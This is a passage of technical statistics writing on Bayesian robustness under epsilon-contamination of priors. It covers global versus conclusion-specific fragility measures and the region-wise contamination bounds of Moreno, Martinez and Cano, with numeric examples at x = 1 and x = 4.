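At x = 1, the bounds change gradually, so the choice between ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.10 makes little difference. At x = 4, even 1% contamination of the prior and of the data reduces the bound to 0.58. The difference comes from R and s/m(y), which should accompany the grid. In a large model, log R is easier to report. If it is far above log(1/ε), unrestricted prior contamination can overwhelm the baseline.

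R describes the whole model, so it does not show which conclusions are fragile. Gustafson and Wasserman make the same point about their measure, which has the same value for one parameter as for all of them together. The largest ε at which a particular conclusion still holds is a more specific summary. With an exact likelihood, θ > 0 remains more probable than not under every prior in the contamination set until ε exceeds 0.32 at x = 1 and 0.99 at x = 4. The lower posterior probability of the classical 95% interval stays at or above 0.90 only up to ε = 0.057 at x = 1 and ε = 0.002 at x = 4. The conflicting observation, x = 4, therefore makes the sign of θ more certain but the interval much less reliable.

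A single ε may also be too crude. Moreno, Martinez and Cano (1996), in *Local Robustness and Influence for Contamination Classes of Prior Distributions*, argue that people usually doubt the tails of a prior more than its centre. They fix the prior probabilities of a few regions and let ε differ between them, starting with 0.1 in the centre and rising to 0.4 in the tails. (If the contamination is unrestricted, ε has to be constant, since otherwise the mixtures would not all have total probability 1.)

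Moreno and colleagues use the same prior and likelihood as the running example, fix the quartiles at ±0.954 and bound the posterior probability that θ ≤ 0. At x = 1, with ε = 0.2 everywhere, this probability ranges from 0.15 to 0.32, a width of 0.17. They report a width of 0.14, which is correct only when the contamination is confined to the central region. If ε is 0 in the central region and 0.5 in the tails, the range narrows to 0.18–0.28.

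Moreno and colleagues also contaminate one region at a time to see where further elicitation would help most. At x = 1, contaminating only the central region produces a range of width 0.14, compared with 0.01 for the left tail and 0.02 for the right. Asking the expert for more detail about the tails would barely narrow the range. If the expert also confirms that the prior median is 0, which divides the central region in two, the range with ε = 0.2 in every region narrows from 0.15–0.32 to 0.18–0.26.
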